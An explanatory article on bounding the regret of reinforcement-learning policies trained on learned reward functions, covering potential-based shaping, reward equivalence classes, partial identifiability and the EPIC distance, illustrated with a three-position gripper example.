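# Bounding the regret of policies trained on learned reward functions, and the role of potential-based reward shaping

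## Regret, learned rewards and potential-based shaping

In reinforcement learning, a robot or program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, where reward is a number attached to each step. A designer can write down the rule for that number in a board game, but nobody can do so reliably for most physical tasks. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of inserting a peg into a hole from camera images, a task that is simple to describe but whose reward engineers usually have to learn from data. The learned reward is a function fitted to that data, used in place of the true reward, which is the one the designers meant. A robot trained on the learned reward may do badly by the true reward, and the amount of true reward it loses is its regret.

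One can bound regret before training by measuring the distance between the learned reward and the true one and proving that a small distance implies low regret. A useful measure must ignore differences between rewards that do not affect behaviour. The best-known source of such differences is potential-based shaping, which can change a reward function greatly without changing the optimal policies.

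### Decision processes, return and regret

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a distribution over starting states, and a transition function T(s' | s, a), also called the dynamics, which gives the probability of reaching state s' after taking action a in state s. A reward function R(s, a, s') assigns a number to each transition. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Designers typically know the states, the actions and the discount factor exactly. They can observe the dynamics only by running the robot, and they do not have the true reward in usable form.

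A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. One run of the policy produces a sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on, and the return of the run is the discounted sum of its rewards:

R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The expected return G(π) averages this sum over the starting states and any randomness in the policy and the dynamics. An optimal policy maximizes G(π). Most of the theory assumes runs that never end, and a discount factor below 1 keeps their sums finite.

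Suppose a gripper on a slide has three positions, numbered 0, 1 and 2. At each step it can move left, stay or move right, but moving left at position 0 or right at position 2 leaves it in place. The true reward is 1 for ending a step at position 2 and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. From position 2, the gripper does best to remain there, for a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From position 1, the best action is to move right, which gives 1 immediately and 0.9 × 10 afterwards, again 10 in total. From position 0, the first move gives no reward, so the best return is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The optimal values of the three positions are therefore (9, 10, 10).

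Regret is the return, under the true reward, that is lost by using one policy instead of a better one, usually the best:

regret(π) = G(best policy) − G(π)

Suppose the gripper starts at position 0. If it idles for one step before setting off, its return is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and its regret is 9 − 8.1 = 0.9. If it never reaches position 2, its return is 0 and its regret is 9. The size of the regret depends on the units of the reward, which are arbitrary, so some of the theory uses normalised regret, which is regret divided by the difference between the best and worst possible returns. Here that difference is 9 − 0 = 9, so the normalised regret is 0.1 in the first case and 1, the maximum, in the second.

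### How a reward is learned, and why watching the robot is a poor test of it

Engineers can fit a reward to human judgement in several ways. In regression, people label transitions or short stretches of behaviour with numbers, and a model learns to predict the labels. In preference comparisons, people pick the better of two stretches of behaviour, and the model learns a reward under which the preferred stretch has the higher total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations and looks for a reward that explains them. This problem is underdetermined because many rewards explain the same demonstrations. A person who guides the gripper from position 0 to position 2 and holds it there demonstrates behaviour that fits the true reward, ten times the true reward, and a reward of zero everywhere, under which no behaviour is better than any other.

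The obvious way to judge a learned reward is to train a policy on it and watch what the robot does. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method. They object that training often takes a lot of computation and that it can fail for reasons unrelated to the reward. If the robot flails, the observer cannot tell whether the reward was wrong or the optimiser failed to optimise a correct one, and may throw away a good reward.

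The opposite error, passing a wrong reward function, is worse because it goes unnoticed. Suppose a robot can reach three states, A, B and C, and the user prefers A to B and B to C. The learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. As long as the robot can reach A, it goes there and passes the test, which checks only the top-ranked state. If A is blocked, the robot goes to C, the state the user likes least.

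A change in the dynamics can cause the same problem without removing any state. Gleave and colleagues built two reward functions for a small grid, one of which includes a cliff at the edge with a penalty of 4 points. When every move succeeds, both rewards have the same optimal path, so a trained policy doesn't reveal the difference between them. When the agent sometimes slips, the best policy under the reward with the cliff takes a longer route, with a penalty of 1, to avoid the edge. This matters for physical robots, which can slip and are seldom deployed on the same kind of floor they were trained on.

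Their experiments include a case where this went wrong with a learned reward. In the task, PointMaze, a simulated point mass has to steer around a wall to a goal. Policies trained on the true reward had an average return of −5.19 (closer to zero is better). Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a policy and a reward together, produced two reward models. The policies trained alongside them had returns of −5.43 and −5.05, so judged by those policies, both rewards looked good. But new policies trained from scratch on the same two rewards, in the same maze, had returns of only −27.3 and −30.7. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions the original policies took but misleading on those a new policy tries while it is still learning.

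Retraining did expose the fault in this case, and when the true reward is available for scoring, the rollout method directly measures a trained policy's regret, though only in the environment where the policy runs. Comparing the reward functions themselves requires no policy training, so the result does not depend on the optimiser, but it does require a reference reward. Benchmarks provide the true reward. Outside benchmarks it is rarely available, and the learned reward has to be compared with a proxy fitted to more data or with other learned rewards.

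### The shaping theorem of 1999

Much of the answer to which differences such a comparison should overlook comes from older work on adding hints to sparse rewards. Designers often add these hints so that the learner gets some guidance before it first succeeds, but the hints can backfire. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recount the standard case. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

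A bonus can change the gripper's best policy in the same way. Suppose we add a bonus of 2 for every move to the right that changes its position. Staying at position 2 is still worth 10, but repeatedly stepping back to position 1 and returning earns alternating rewards of 0 and 3, which are worth 0.9 × 3 / (1 − 0.81), or about 14.2. The best policy under the new reward therefore moves back and forth between positions 1 and 2 forever. Starting from position 0, this policy earns about 4.7 under the true reward, compared with a maximum of 9, so its normalised regret is 0.47.

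The remedy is to charge for the way back whatever the way forward earned. Give every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward for moving from s to s' the term

F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that if F has this form, then R + F and R have exactly the same optimal policies, for any R and any dynamics. They also proved that if F does not have this form, then there are some dynamics and some reward R for which no policy that is optimal under R + F is optimal under R.

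The first direction takes only a few lines. Along a run s₀, s₁, s₂, … the added terms contribute

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁). The two cancel. So do +γ²Φ(s₂) and −γ²Φ(s₂), and so on down the line; mathematicians say that the sum telescopes. After n steps only the two ends are left:

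γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

As n grows, γⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the first of these terms vanishes if Φ is bounded, as it always is with finitely many states. The term remains if a run ends after finitely many steps, so episodes that end need separate treatment. In a run that never ends, shaping only adds −Φ(s₀) to the return. The policy doesn't affect where the run starts, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policy doesn't change.

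The argument proves more than the theorem states, because shaping shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount. This preserves the whole ranking of policies by expected return (the policy ordering), including the order among the bad ones. It also leaves the difference between any two policies' returns unchanged, so regret is the same under the original and shaped rewards. Klassen similarly states that, under any policy, shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the value of state s.

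### Shaping on the slide

Let the gripper's potential be Φ = (0, 5, 10), rising towards the rewarded end. With γ = 0.9 the rewards become:

| Move | True reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 to 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| 1 to 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | −5.5 | −5.5 |
| 2 to 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The task is hard to guess from the last column alone, because resting at position 2, which is the goal, now earns nothing, while moving toward it earns a good deal. At position 2, staying is worth 0 to the gripper, and moving left is worth −5.5 + 0.9 × 5 = −1. At position 1, moving right is worth 5 + 0.9 × 0 = 5, staying is worth 4, and moving left is worth 3.1. At position 0, moving right is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, and waiting is worth 8.1. The optimal values have changed from (9, 10, 10) to (9, 5, 0),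 which is the old list minus Φ, but the best action at each position is the same. The margins between actions are also the same. At position 1, the three actions were worth 10, 9 and 8.1 under the true reward, and each has lost exactly 5.

The shuttling that ruined the simple bonus no longer gains anything from shaping. A gripper that steps left from position 2 and comes back collects shaping terms of −5.5 and 0.9 × 4, which total −1.9. One that stays at position 2 for both steps collects −1 and 0.9 × −1, which also total −1.9, but the gripper that moves loses a step of true reward.

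### Why no other added term is safe

The second direction of the theorem starts with an added term F that, for each state s, gives every infinite run from s the same discounted total, −Φ(s). This total equals F on the first step plus γ times the total from the next state s', so −Φ(s) = F(s, a, s') − γΦ(s'). Rearranging gives F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s), which is potential-based shaping. Any F of another form therefore gives different totals to at least two runs that start in the same state.

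This difference can change which policy is optimal. If the dynamics let the robot choose between the two runs, and a reward R favours the run with the lower F total by less than the gap between the totals, the robot should take that run under R alone but the other run under R + F. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) explains this in the language of physics, where a force field is conservative if the energy needed to get from one point to another does not depend on the route. The conservative rewards are exactly the potential-based shaping terms.

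The theorem does not imply that every hint that isn't potential-based is harmful in every task. With the gripper's original true reward, a bonus for moving right changes the best policy only if it exceeds 10/9, or about 1.11, so a bonus of 1 does no harm. If the true reward is halved, the same bonus makes the gripper shuttle. In the survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) states that no other form is guaranteed to be safe for all dynamics, which is a weaker claim than that every useful hint must be potential-based. Bahrpeyma adds that guaranteed safety does not ensure faster learning.

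A theorem that covers all dynamics might rule out hints that are safe in practice, because it includes worlds where the gripper can jump from position 0 to position 2, which the real gripper cannot do. Jenner and colleagues largely addressed this problem. They assume only a list of possible transitions and that, wherever a state can lead to two different next states, different actions can lead to them. Potential-based shaping is then still the only added term that preserves the optimal policies for every reward and all dynamics consistent with the list. The slide meets the condition on actions, so ruling out the jump does not allow any other added terms.

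More changes of reward preserve the optimal policies when the dynamics, including the transition probabilities, are fixed and only the given task is considered. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) extended the 1999 result in this direction in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They characterised every change of reward, additive or not, that preserves the optimal policies of a given task.

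### What a distance between rewards has to do

The slide also shows why simple subtraction is a bad way to compare two rewards. Averaged over the nine combinations of position and action, the shaped reward in the table differs from the true one by 21.5/9, or about 2.4, which is large when the true reward never exceeds 1. A faulty learned reward that gives 1 for ending a step at position 1 instead of position 2 differs from the true reward by 1 on six of the nine combinations, for an average of about 0.67. By this measure, the faulty reward is much closer to the true one. But a policy trained on the shaped reward has no regret, while one trained on the faulty reward keeps the gripper at position 1 and, from a start at position 0, has a normalised regret of 1.

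A useful distance should therefore be zero between the true reward and its shaped version, even though they are different functions. A pseudometric allows this, whereas a metric is zero only between identical objects. Like a metric, a pseudometric gives every object zero distance from itself, is symmetric, and obeys the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z). The triangle inequality is useful when the true reward is hard to evaluate. Once engineers have shown that a proxy is within ε of the true reward, they know that a learned reward at distance d from the proxy is at most d + ε from the true reward.

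Comparing two rewards requires a coverage distribution, a probability distribution over transitions (s, a, s') that sets how much each transition counts. The average over nine combinations weighted them equally. If the data had instead come from a gripper that stayed at position 0, the faulty reward and the true one would agree on every recorded transition, and their distance would be zero. The rollout method has the same limitation, as Gleave and colleagues acknowledge, because a black-box test of a reward has predictive power only for the transitions visited during the test. With a distance, however, the engineer chooses the coverage explicitly and can widen it to include states that no trained policy has yet visited.

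## Choosing which differences between rewards count as harmless

Before computing a distance between rewards, an engineer has to decide which rewards to treat as equivalent, meaning at distance zero from one another. If these equivalence classes are too small, the distance will be positive even for differences that cannot affect the robot's behaviour, while classes that are too large can put a dangerous reward at distance zero from the true one. The main differences that might be treated as harmless, from the safest to the most permissive, are positive scaling, potential-based shaping, next-state redistribution, and any change that keeps the optimal policies in one given environment.

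### Scaling, shaping and redistribution

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. If the gripper earns 10 instead of 1 for ending a step at position 2, its optimal values rise from (9, 10, 10) to (90, 100, 100). Idling for one step at position 0 now gives a regret of 9 instead of 0.9, but the normalised regret is still 0.1. The factor must be positive because a negative one reverses the ranking of policies and zero makes all policies equal.

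Potential-based shaping does not change the regret of any policy. Gleave and colleagues point out that adding a constant to every reward is shaping with a constant potential, so it needs no separate class. For example, with γ = 0.9 and Φ = 10 everywhere, the shaping term is 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 on every move. The gripper then earns 0 for ending a step at position 2 and −1 for ending it elsewhere. Its optimal values fall by 10, to (−1, 0, 0), and it still heads for position 2.

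Next-state redistribution, which Skalse and colleagues introduced in their paper on invariance, changes the rewards for the various states an action can lead to while keeping their average. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ differ by redistribution if, for every state s and action a,

Σ T(s' | s, a) R₁(s, a, s') = Σ T(s' | s, a) R₂(s, a, s')

where the sums run over the next states s'. Suppose the slide wears, so that a move to the right from position 1 succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the gripper where it was. The true reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a slip, an average of 0.8. A learned reward of 0.5 for a success and 2 for a slip has the average 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8 as well. This looks perverse, because a slip earns four times as much as a success. But the gripper can't choose to slip. It can only choose to attempt the move, and the attempt is worth the same under both rewards,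 so every policy has the same expected return.

On the original slide, each action has only one possible outcome, so redistribution can change the reward only for impossible moves. For example, a learned reward of 1,000 for jumping from position 0 to position 2 makes no difference to a gripper that cannot jump.

What an engineer must know to tell whether a change is harmless depends on the type of change. Scaling is harmless for any discount factor γ and any dynamics. Shaping is harmless under any dynamics as long as the shaping term matches γ, since the same potential gives a different term at 0.9 than at 0.99. Whether redistribution is harmless depends only on the dynamics. If the worn slide gets worse and the move succeeds only half the time, an attempt earns 0.5 on average under the true reward and 1.25 under the learned one, and the two rewards no longer rank all policies the same way.

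### When two rewards rank all policies alike

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that two rewards have the same policy ordering exactly when scaling, shaping and redistribution, applied in any order, turn one into the other. The theorem holds for a given γ and given dynamics, and assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the robot can reach every state. Proving that the three changes preserve the ordering is easy, but proving that only they and their combinations do is harder.

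The proof rewrites the expected return. For a policy π, let d(s, a) be the expected number of times it takes action a in state s, with later times discounted, and let r(s, a) be the average reward for doing so. Then

G(π) = Σ d(s, a) r(s, a)

where the sum runs over all states and actions. Only the averages r matter, which takes care of redistribution. As the policy varies, the lists d fill out a solid region in a flat space, and G is a linear function on that region. Two such functions can order all its points alike only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Scaling supplies the multiple, and shaping supplies the constant, since it shifts every policy's return by the same amount.

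Skalse and Abate count dimensions to prove the remaining claim, that if two rewards give every policy the same return, their averages differ only by shaping. On the slide, r has 3 × 3 = 9 entries and the lists d span 7 dimensions, so the changes to r that leave every return the same form a space of 9 − 7 = 2 dimensions. Shaping with a potential that averages zero over the starting states is such a change, and these potentials also form a space of 2 dimensions. One space lies inside the other and has the same dimension, so they are the same space.

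The same counting shows that only a small part of a reward function affects behaviour. A reward on the slide consists of 27 numbers, one for each combination of position, action and next position, including the impossible ones. Redistribution accounts for 18 of these degrees of freedom, shaping for 3 and scaling for 1. The remaining 5 determine the ranking of all policies.

The engineer does not need to know the starting distribution. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes that if two rewards order policies the same way for one starting distribution, they do so for all of them. The dynamics can still matter, even for reward models that redistribution alone cannot change. Many reward models are of this kind because they take only the state and action as input. Shaping followed by averaging over next states can change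 them, by adding γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), where Φ is the potential and the expectation over the next state s′ depends on the dynamics.

Even an engineer who knows nothing about the dynamics can safely ignore some differences besides scaling and shaping. Skalse and Abate give an example that carries over to the slide. Let two rewards be zero except when the gripper tries to move right from position 1. The first gives 1 if the move succeeds and 0.5 if the gripper slips and stays put, and the second swaps the two amounts. However often the gripper slips, the attempt earns a positive reward on average under both, and nothing else earns anything, so the two rewards order all policies alike. But no single scaling factor and potential turn one into the other. The class that Gleave and colleagues chose for EPIC, scaling and shaping, is therefore slightly stricter than necessary, but it errs on the safe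 side by counting some harmless differences as harmful.

### Rewards that share only their best policies

The most permissive candidate treats two rewards as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in one given environment. Skalse and colleagues construct every reward equivalent to a given one by first assigning each state an arbitrary number ψ(s), which becomes its new optimal value. They then choose the new reward R so that the average of R(s, a, s') + γψ(s') over next states s' equals ψ(s) if a was optimal under the old reward, and is lower otherwise.

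On the slide, the simplest choice is ψ = 0 everywhere. Optimal actions then earn 0, and every other action can earn any negative reward. Suppose moving left from position 2 earns −10 and every other non-optimal action earns −1. The best policy is still to go to position 2 and stay there. But starting from position 0, a gripper that never moves has a return of −10 under the new reward, while one that shuttles between positions 1 and 2 has about −43. Under the true reward their returns are 0 and 4.7, so the new reward reverses their ranking.

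This matters because training often fails to find an optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole policy ordering. A robot whose training stops early has a policy from the middle of the ranking, which this class leaves unconstrained.

The other weakness is that the optimal policies depend on the dynamics. If every move succeeds, a distance based on this class would be zero between the earlier grid rewards with and without a cliff, which Gleave and colleagues call Cliff and Path. But suppose a robot is trained on Path, the learned reward, when Cliff is the true one, and the floor turns out to be slippery. The robot then has no reason to leave the middle row of the 3 × 3 grid for the safer top row. EPIC uses a stricter class, and its distance between the two rewards is 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. The EPIC distance can still be 0 when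 a harmless difference is large, as Gleave and colleagues found when they compared a sparse reward on the same grid with a rescaled and shaped version that looks quite different.

Redistribution is harder to classify. If the engineer knows the dynamics and they won't change, counting it as harmless removes false alarms such as the 1,000 for an impossible jump. If the dynamics may change, some of those alarms are real. EPIC ignores only scaling and shaping, whereas the distances that *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines for known dynamics also ignore redistribution.

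### Why the L2 distance fails

The L2 distance is the square root of the average squared difference between two rewards. It counts every harmless change as a difference, and scaling alone makes it useless as a guide to regret, as two examples in the STARC paper show. A reward R and its multiple cR, with c positive, rank all policies the same way, but the distance between them grows without limit as c grows. The rewards εR and −εR rank all policies in opposite orders (unless R is constant), but the distance between them approaches zero as ε shrinks.

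The true reward R on the slide is 1 for three of the nine combinations of position and action and 0 for the rest, so its L2 distance from zero is √(3/9), or about 0.58. Its distance from a copy multiplied by 100 is 99 times as large, about 57, although training on the copy causes no regret. With ε = 0.01, the distance between εR and −εR is only about 0.012, but a gripper trained on −εR always avoids position 2 and, starting from position 0, has a normalised regret of 1.

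To get a workable distance between two equivalence classes, we have to fix the size of each reward before comparing them. Gleave and colleagues show that without this step, the distance between the closest members of the two classes is zero for every pair of rewards. Each class contains copies of its reward scaled down as far as one likes, and two very small rewards are always close.

### What preferences and demonstrations leave open

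The choice of class also depends on the type of data the reward was learned from, because some differences from the true reward remain no matter how much data there is. Statisticians call such a reward partially identifiable. Skalse and colleagues determined which differences remain for the common data sources, assuming that the learner has unlimited data and a correct model of the person who supplied it.

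| Source of data | Changes of reward that the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of short stretches | Rewards of impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state; rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Demonstrations by a noisy expert | Shaping and redistribution; rewards of unreachable transitions |
| A complete optimal policy | Any change that keeps the optimal policies |

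In the standard model of noisy comparisons, people make more mistakes when the two returns are close. If the noise parameter is 1, they prefer a stretch with return G₁ to one with return G₂ with probability e^G₁ / (e^G₁ + e^G₂). Comparisons of short stretches can then distinguish even rewards that differ only by shaping, which train the same behaviour. For example, labellers might compare one step of rest at position 2 with a move from position 0 to position 1. Under the true reward, the returns are 1 and 0, and the model predicts that labellers prefer the rest 73% of the time. Under the shaped reward of the first table, the returns are 0 and 4.5, and the model predicts that they prefer the rest 1% of the time.

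Comparing complete runs leaves more differences between rewards undetected. Shaping changes the return of an endless run by −Φ(s₀), so if all runs start at position 0, it shifts both returns in any comparison equally and the labeller's answer stays the same. These comparisons still reveal redistribution, because the labeller sees whether the gripper slipped.

Error-free comparisons can be less informative than noisy ones, because the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart two returns are, while perfect answers show only which is higher. Suppose a robot makes a single choice between a sure reward of 2 and an even chance of 3 or 0. The sure reward is better, since the gamble is worth 1.5 on average. A learned reward that replaces the 3 with a 5 ranks the outcomes the same way, but it raises the gamble's value to 2.5, so the robot takes the gamble. With error-free answers, people would have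 to compare the sure reward with the gamble itself, not just with its possible outcomes, to expose the error.

Mistakes are informative in demonstrations too. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its value. At position 1 on the slide, moving right, staying and moving left are worth 10, 9 and 8.1, so such a demonstrator (again with a noise parameter of 1) chooses them 66%, 24% and 10% of the time. Shaping lowers all three values by 5 and redistribution leaves them unchanged. Neither affects the percentages, so a learner cannot detect either change from the demonstrations. Both changes preserve the policy ordering, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) concludes that a learner with the right model of such a demonstrator recovers the true ordering. The learned reward may still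 be at a positive EPIC distance from the true one, because EPIC does not ignore redistribution.

A perfect demonstrator reveals much less about the reward. The slide reward with penalties of 1 and 10 for wrong actions fits perfect demonstrations as well as the true reward does, so the learner can't tell from the data which wrong actions are worse. If the learner sees only the demonstrator's runs, the data constrain the rewards even less in places the demonstrator never visits.

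People are neither perfect nor exactly Boltzmann-rational, so the learner's model of them will be wrong to some degree. Skalse and Abate found that a learner that assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator still recovers the policy ordering if it has the wrong noise parameter, but not if its model of the demonstrator is wrong in any other way. A learner that assumes perfect demonstrations cannot recover the ordering even from flawless data.

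## Bounding regret without a model of the dynamics: EPIC

Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance between reward functions that Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020, ignores only positive scaling and potential-based shaping. Both leave the best policies unchanged under any dynamics, so an engineer can compute the distance without knowing how the robot moves. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls EPIC the pioneering distance of its kind and describes such distances as well suited to judging a reward offline when a dataset with true rewards exists. A small EPIC distance provably implies a small regret, but the constants in the bound are so large that even on the slide the guarantee is useful only for distances below about 0.01.

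### Computing the distance

EPIC needs a distribution D_S over states, a distribution D_A over actions, and a coverage distribution over transitions. The engineer uses D_S and D_A to canonicalise each reward, which means replacing it with one fixed representative of all its shaped versions. The coverage distribution then sets how much each transition counts when the two canonical rewards are compared. The canonical version of a reward R is

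C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γE[R(s', A, S')] − E[R(s, A, S')] − γE[R(S, A, S')]

where S and S' are independent draws from D_S and A is a draw from D_A. The expectation E[R(s, A, S')] is the average reward for leaving state s with a random action and landing in a random state. If we call this average m(s), the formula adds γm(s') − m(s) and a constant to the reward. Canonicalisation is therefore itself potential-based shaping, with m as the potential, and C(R) has the same optimal policies as R. Because the next states come from D_S and not from the dynamics, the average for position 0 on the slide includes the impossible jump to position 2.

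Shaping R with a potential Φ adds a quantity to each term of the formula. The table lists these quantities and gives their values for the gripper's move from position 1 to position 2, with Φ = (0, 5, 10), γ = 0.9 and equal weight on all states, so the average potential E[Φ] is 5.

| Term of the formula | What Φ adds to it | Move from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| R(s, a, s') | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) | 9 − 5 = 4 |
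| γE[R(s', A, S')] | γ²E[Φ] − γΦ(s') | 4.05 − 9 = −4.95 |
| −E[R(s, A, S')] | −γE[Φ] + Φ(s) | −4.5 + 5 = 0.5 |
| −γE[R(S, A, S')] | −γ²E[Φ] + γE[Φ] | −4.05 + 4.5 = 0.45 |

The extra terms in the middle column cancel in pairs. The γE[Φ] terms cancel only because S and S' have the same distribution. A reward and its shaped version therefore have the same canonical form for any D_S and D_A.

The engineer then compares the two canonical rewards by their Pearson correlation ρ over the coverage distribution, which EPIC converts into a distance:

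D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change the correlation. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes EPIC as invariant to scale, shift and shaping. The correlation is undefined for a reward that consists only of shaping, because its canonical form is zero everywhere.

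In the slide example, with equal weight on the nine combinations of position and action, the true reward and its shaped version have a correlation of 0.39 before canonicalisation, giving a Pearson distance of 0.55. After canonicalisation, both are 2/3 for moves that end at position 2 and −1/3 for all others, so their EPIC distance is 0. The faulty reward, which gives 1 for ending at position 1, becomes 2/3 for moves that end there and −1/3 for all others. Its correlation with the canonicalised true reward is −0.5, so their EPIC distance is √0.75, or about 0.87. EPIC therefore ranks the two learned rewards correctly, whereas plain subtraction put the faulty one closer to the true reward.

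When the state space is larger, the engineer estimates all of this from samples. Gleave and colleagues draw one batch of transitions from the coverage distribution and a second batch of states and actions from D_S and D_A. For each transition in the first batch, they average the reward over the second batch. With 32,768 samples in each batch, this takes about a billion evaluations of the reward function, but no policy training.

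Shaping cancels for any choice of D_S and D_A, but the choice affects how much a single wrong reward value can distort the canonical form. Gleave and colleagues proved that if the reward for one transition, from x to x' by action u, is off by λ, the correction that canonicalisation adds changes by at most λ(1 + γD_S(x))D_A(u)D_S(x'). On the slide with equal weights, this bound is 1.3λ/9, or about 0.14λ. They therefore recommend spreading D_S and D_A widely, so that no single transition has much influence.

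### What the bound states

The main theoretical result in the EPIC paper, its Theorem 4.9, is for finitely many states and actions. Let R be the true reward and D the EPIC distance between it and the learned reward. A policy that is optimal for the learned reward then has a regret under R of at most

16K‖R‖₂D / (1 − γ)

The factor ‖R‖₂ is the root mean square of the true reward over the coverage distribution, and it gives the bound the same units as the reward. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the sum of the discount weights 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. It appears because an error in the reward can recur at every step.

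The coverage constant K measures how well the coverage distribution represents what the robot will do. K times the coverage probability of any transition must be at least the probability that the robot makes that transition at any given time, both under the policy that is optimal for the true reward and under the one that is optimal for the learned reward. If a transition has a coverage probability of 0.001 and the robot makes it at every step, K is at least 1,000. If the coverage distribution gives zero probability to a transition that either policy makes, no K is large enough and the theorem gives no bound.

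Nothing else in the bound depends on the dynamics. An engineer with a distance and a K that is valid for a new environment also has a regret bound for that environment, whereas the rollout method measures regret only where the policy runs. However, K depends on the optimal policies, which EPIC is meant to avoid computing. But if every conceivable transition has equal weight, K never needs to exceed the number of such transitions, which is 27 on the slide.

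### How the proof works

The proof starts by restating the EPIC distance D as an ordinary distance between standardised rewards. It standardises each canonical reward by subtracting its mean over the coverage distribution and dividing by its standard deviation. If the standardised rewards are U and V, with Pearson correlation ρ, the average of (U − V)² is 2 − 2ρ, which equals 4D². Their root mean square difference is therefore 2D. The average absolute difference can't exceed the root mean square, so it is at most 2D.

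Next, consider one policy and compare its returns under U and V. At each step the two rewards differ by some amount that depends on the transition. The policy makes each transition at most K times as often as the coverage distribution does, so the expected difference per step is at most K × 2D. Summing over all steps with discounting gives a difference in returns of at most

δ = 2KD / (1 − γ)

This gives a bound on regret in three steps. Let π₁ be the optimal policy for the true reward and π₂ the optimal policy for the learned reward. Switching from the true reward to the learned one lowers the return of π₁ by at most δ. Under the learned reward, π₂ does at least as well as π₁. Switching back to the true reward lowers the return of π₂ by at most δ. So under the true reward, the return of π₂ is at most 2δ, or 4KD/(1 − γ), below that of π₁.

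That is the regret under the standardised true reward, so we still have to undo the standardisation. Shaping moved the returns of both policies by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. Dividing by the standard deviation rescaled that difference, so the regret has to be multiplied by the size of the canonical reward. Canonicalisation adds up four terms, each of which is R or an average of R, and averaging can't increase the root mean square. The canonical reward is therefore at most four times as large as R, which raises the factor from 4 to 16.

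The argument uses the optimality of π₂ only to show that the learned reward does not rank π₁ above π₂. Skalse and colleagues proved a generalisation to any two policies for which the learned reward ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁. This matters in practice because training seldom reaches the optimum. Their bound limits how much true return a robot can lose whenever training moves it to a policy that the learned reward ranks higher.

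### How loose the bound is

For the gripper, starting at position 0 with equal weight on the nine possible transitions, K is 9, because the first move to the right is certain and has a coverage probability of 1/9. The true reward has a root mean square of √(3/9), or 0.577. The bound is 16 × 9 × 0.577 × 10 × D, or about 831D. No policy can lose more than 9, the difference between the best and worst returns, so the bound is informative only if D is below 9/831, or about 0.011.

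A learned reward can easily exceed that distance without causing any regret. Suppose it gives the full 1 for ending at position 2 but also partial credit for ending at position 1. As long as the credit is less than 1, the best policy still goes to position 2 and stays there, so the regret is zero. A credit of about 0.025 already brings the distance to 0.011. With a credit of 0.5, the distance is 0.26 and the bound is 215.

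Some of this looseness is unavoidable in a result that covers all dynamics. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance between rewards can imply a minimum regret in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the robot does, all policies have the same return, so the regret is zero for any learned reward. A large EPIC distance is therefore a reason to investigate a learned reward, but not proof that it is bad.

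However, some of the looseness comes from the last step of the proof, and an engineer can avoid it. On the slide, the standard deviation σ of the canonical true reward is √(2/9), or 0.47, while the proof bounds it by four times 0.577, or 2.3. Using the computed σ instead gives a regret of at most 4KσD/(1 − γ). For the gripper this is about 170 times D, which is informative for distances up to 0.053. The bound still scales with the size of the reward rather than the range of possible returns, so it does not limit normalised regret, as the STARC paper proves.

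### When the two steps use different distributions

For the figure of 831, canonicalisation on the slide averaged over all 27 combinations of position, action and next position, while the correlation used only the nine possible ones. The proof does not allow this, because the lemmas in the appendix assume that the coverage distribution draws the state, action and next state independently from D_S, D_A and D_S. Skalse and colleagues note that the EPIC paper permits different distributions in the two steps, but that this breaks some of its theoretical results.

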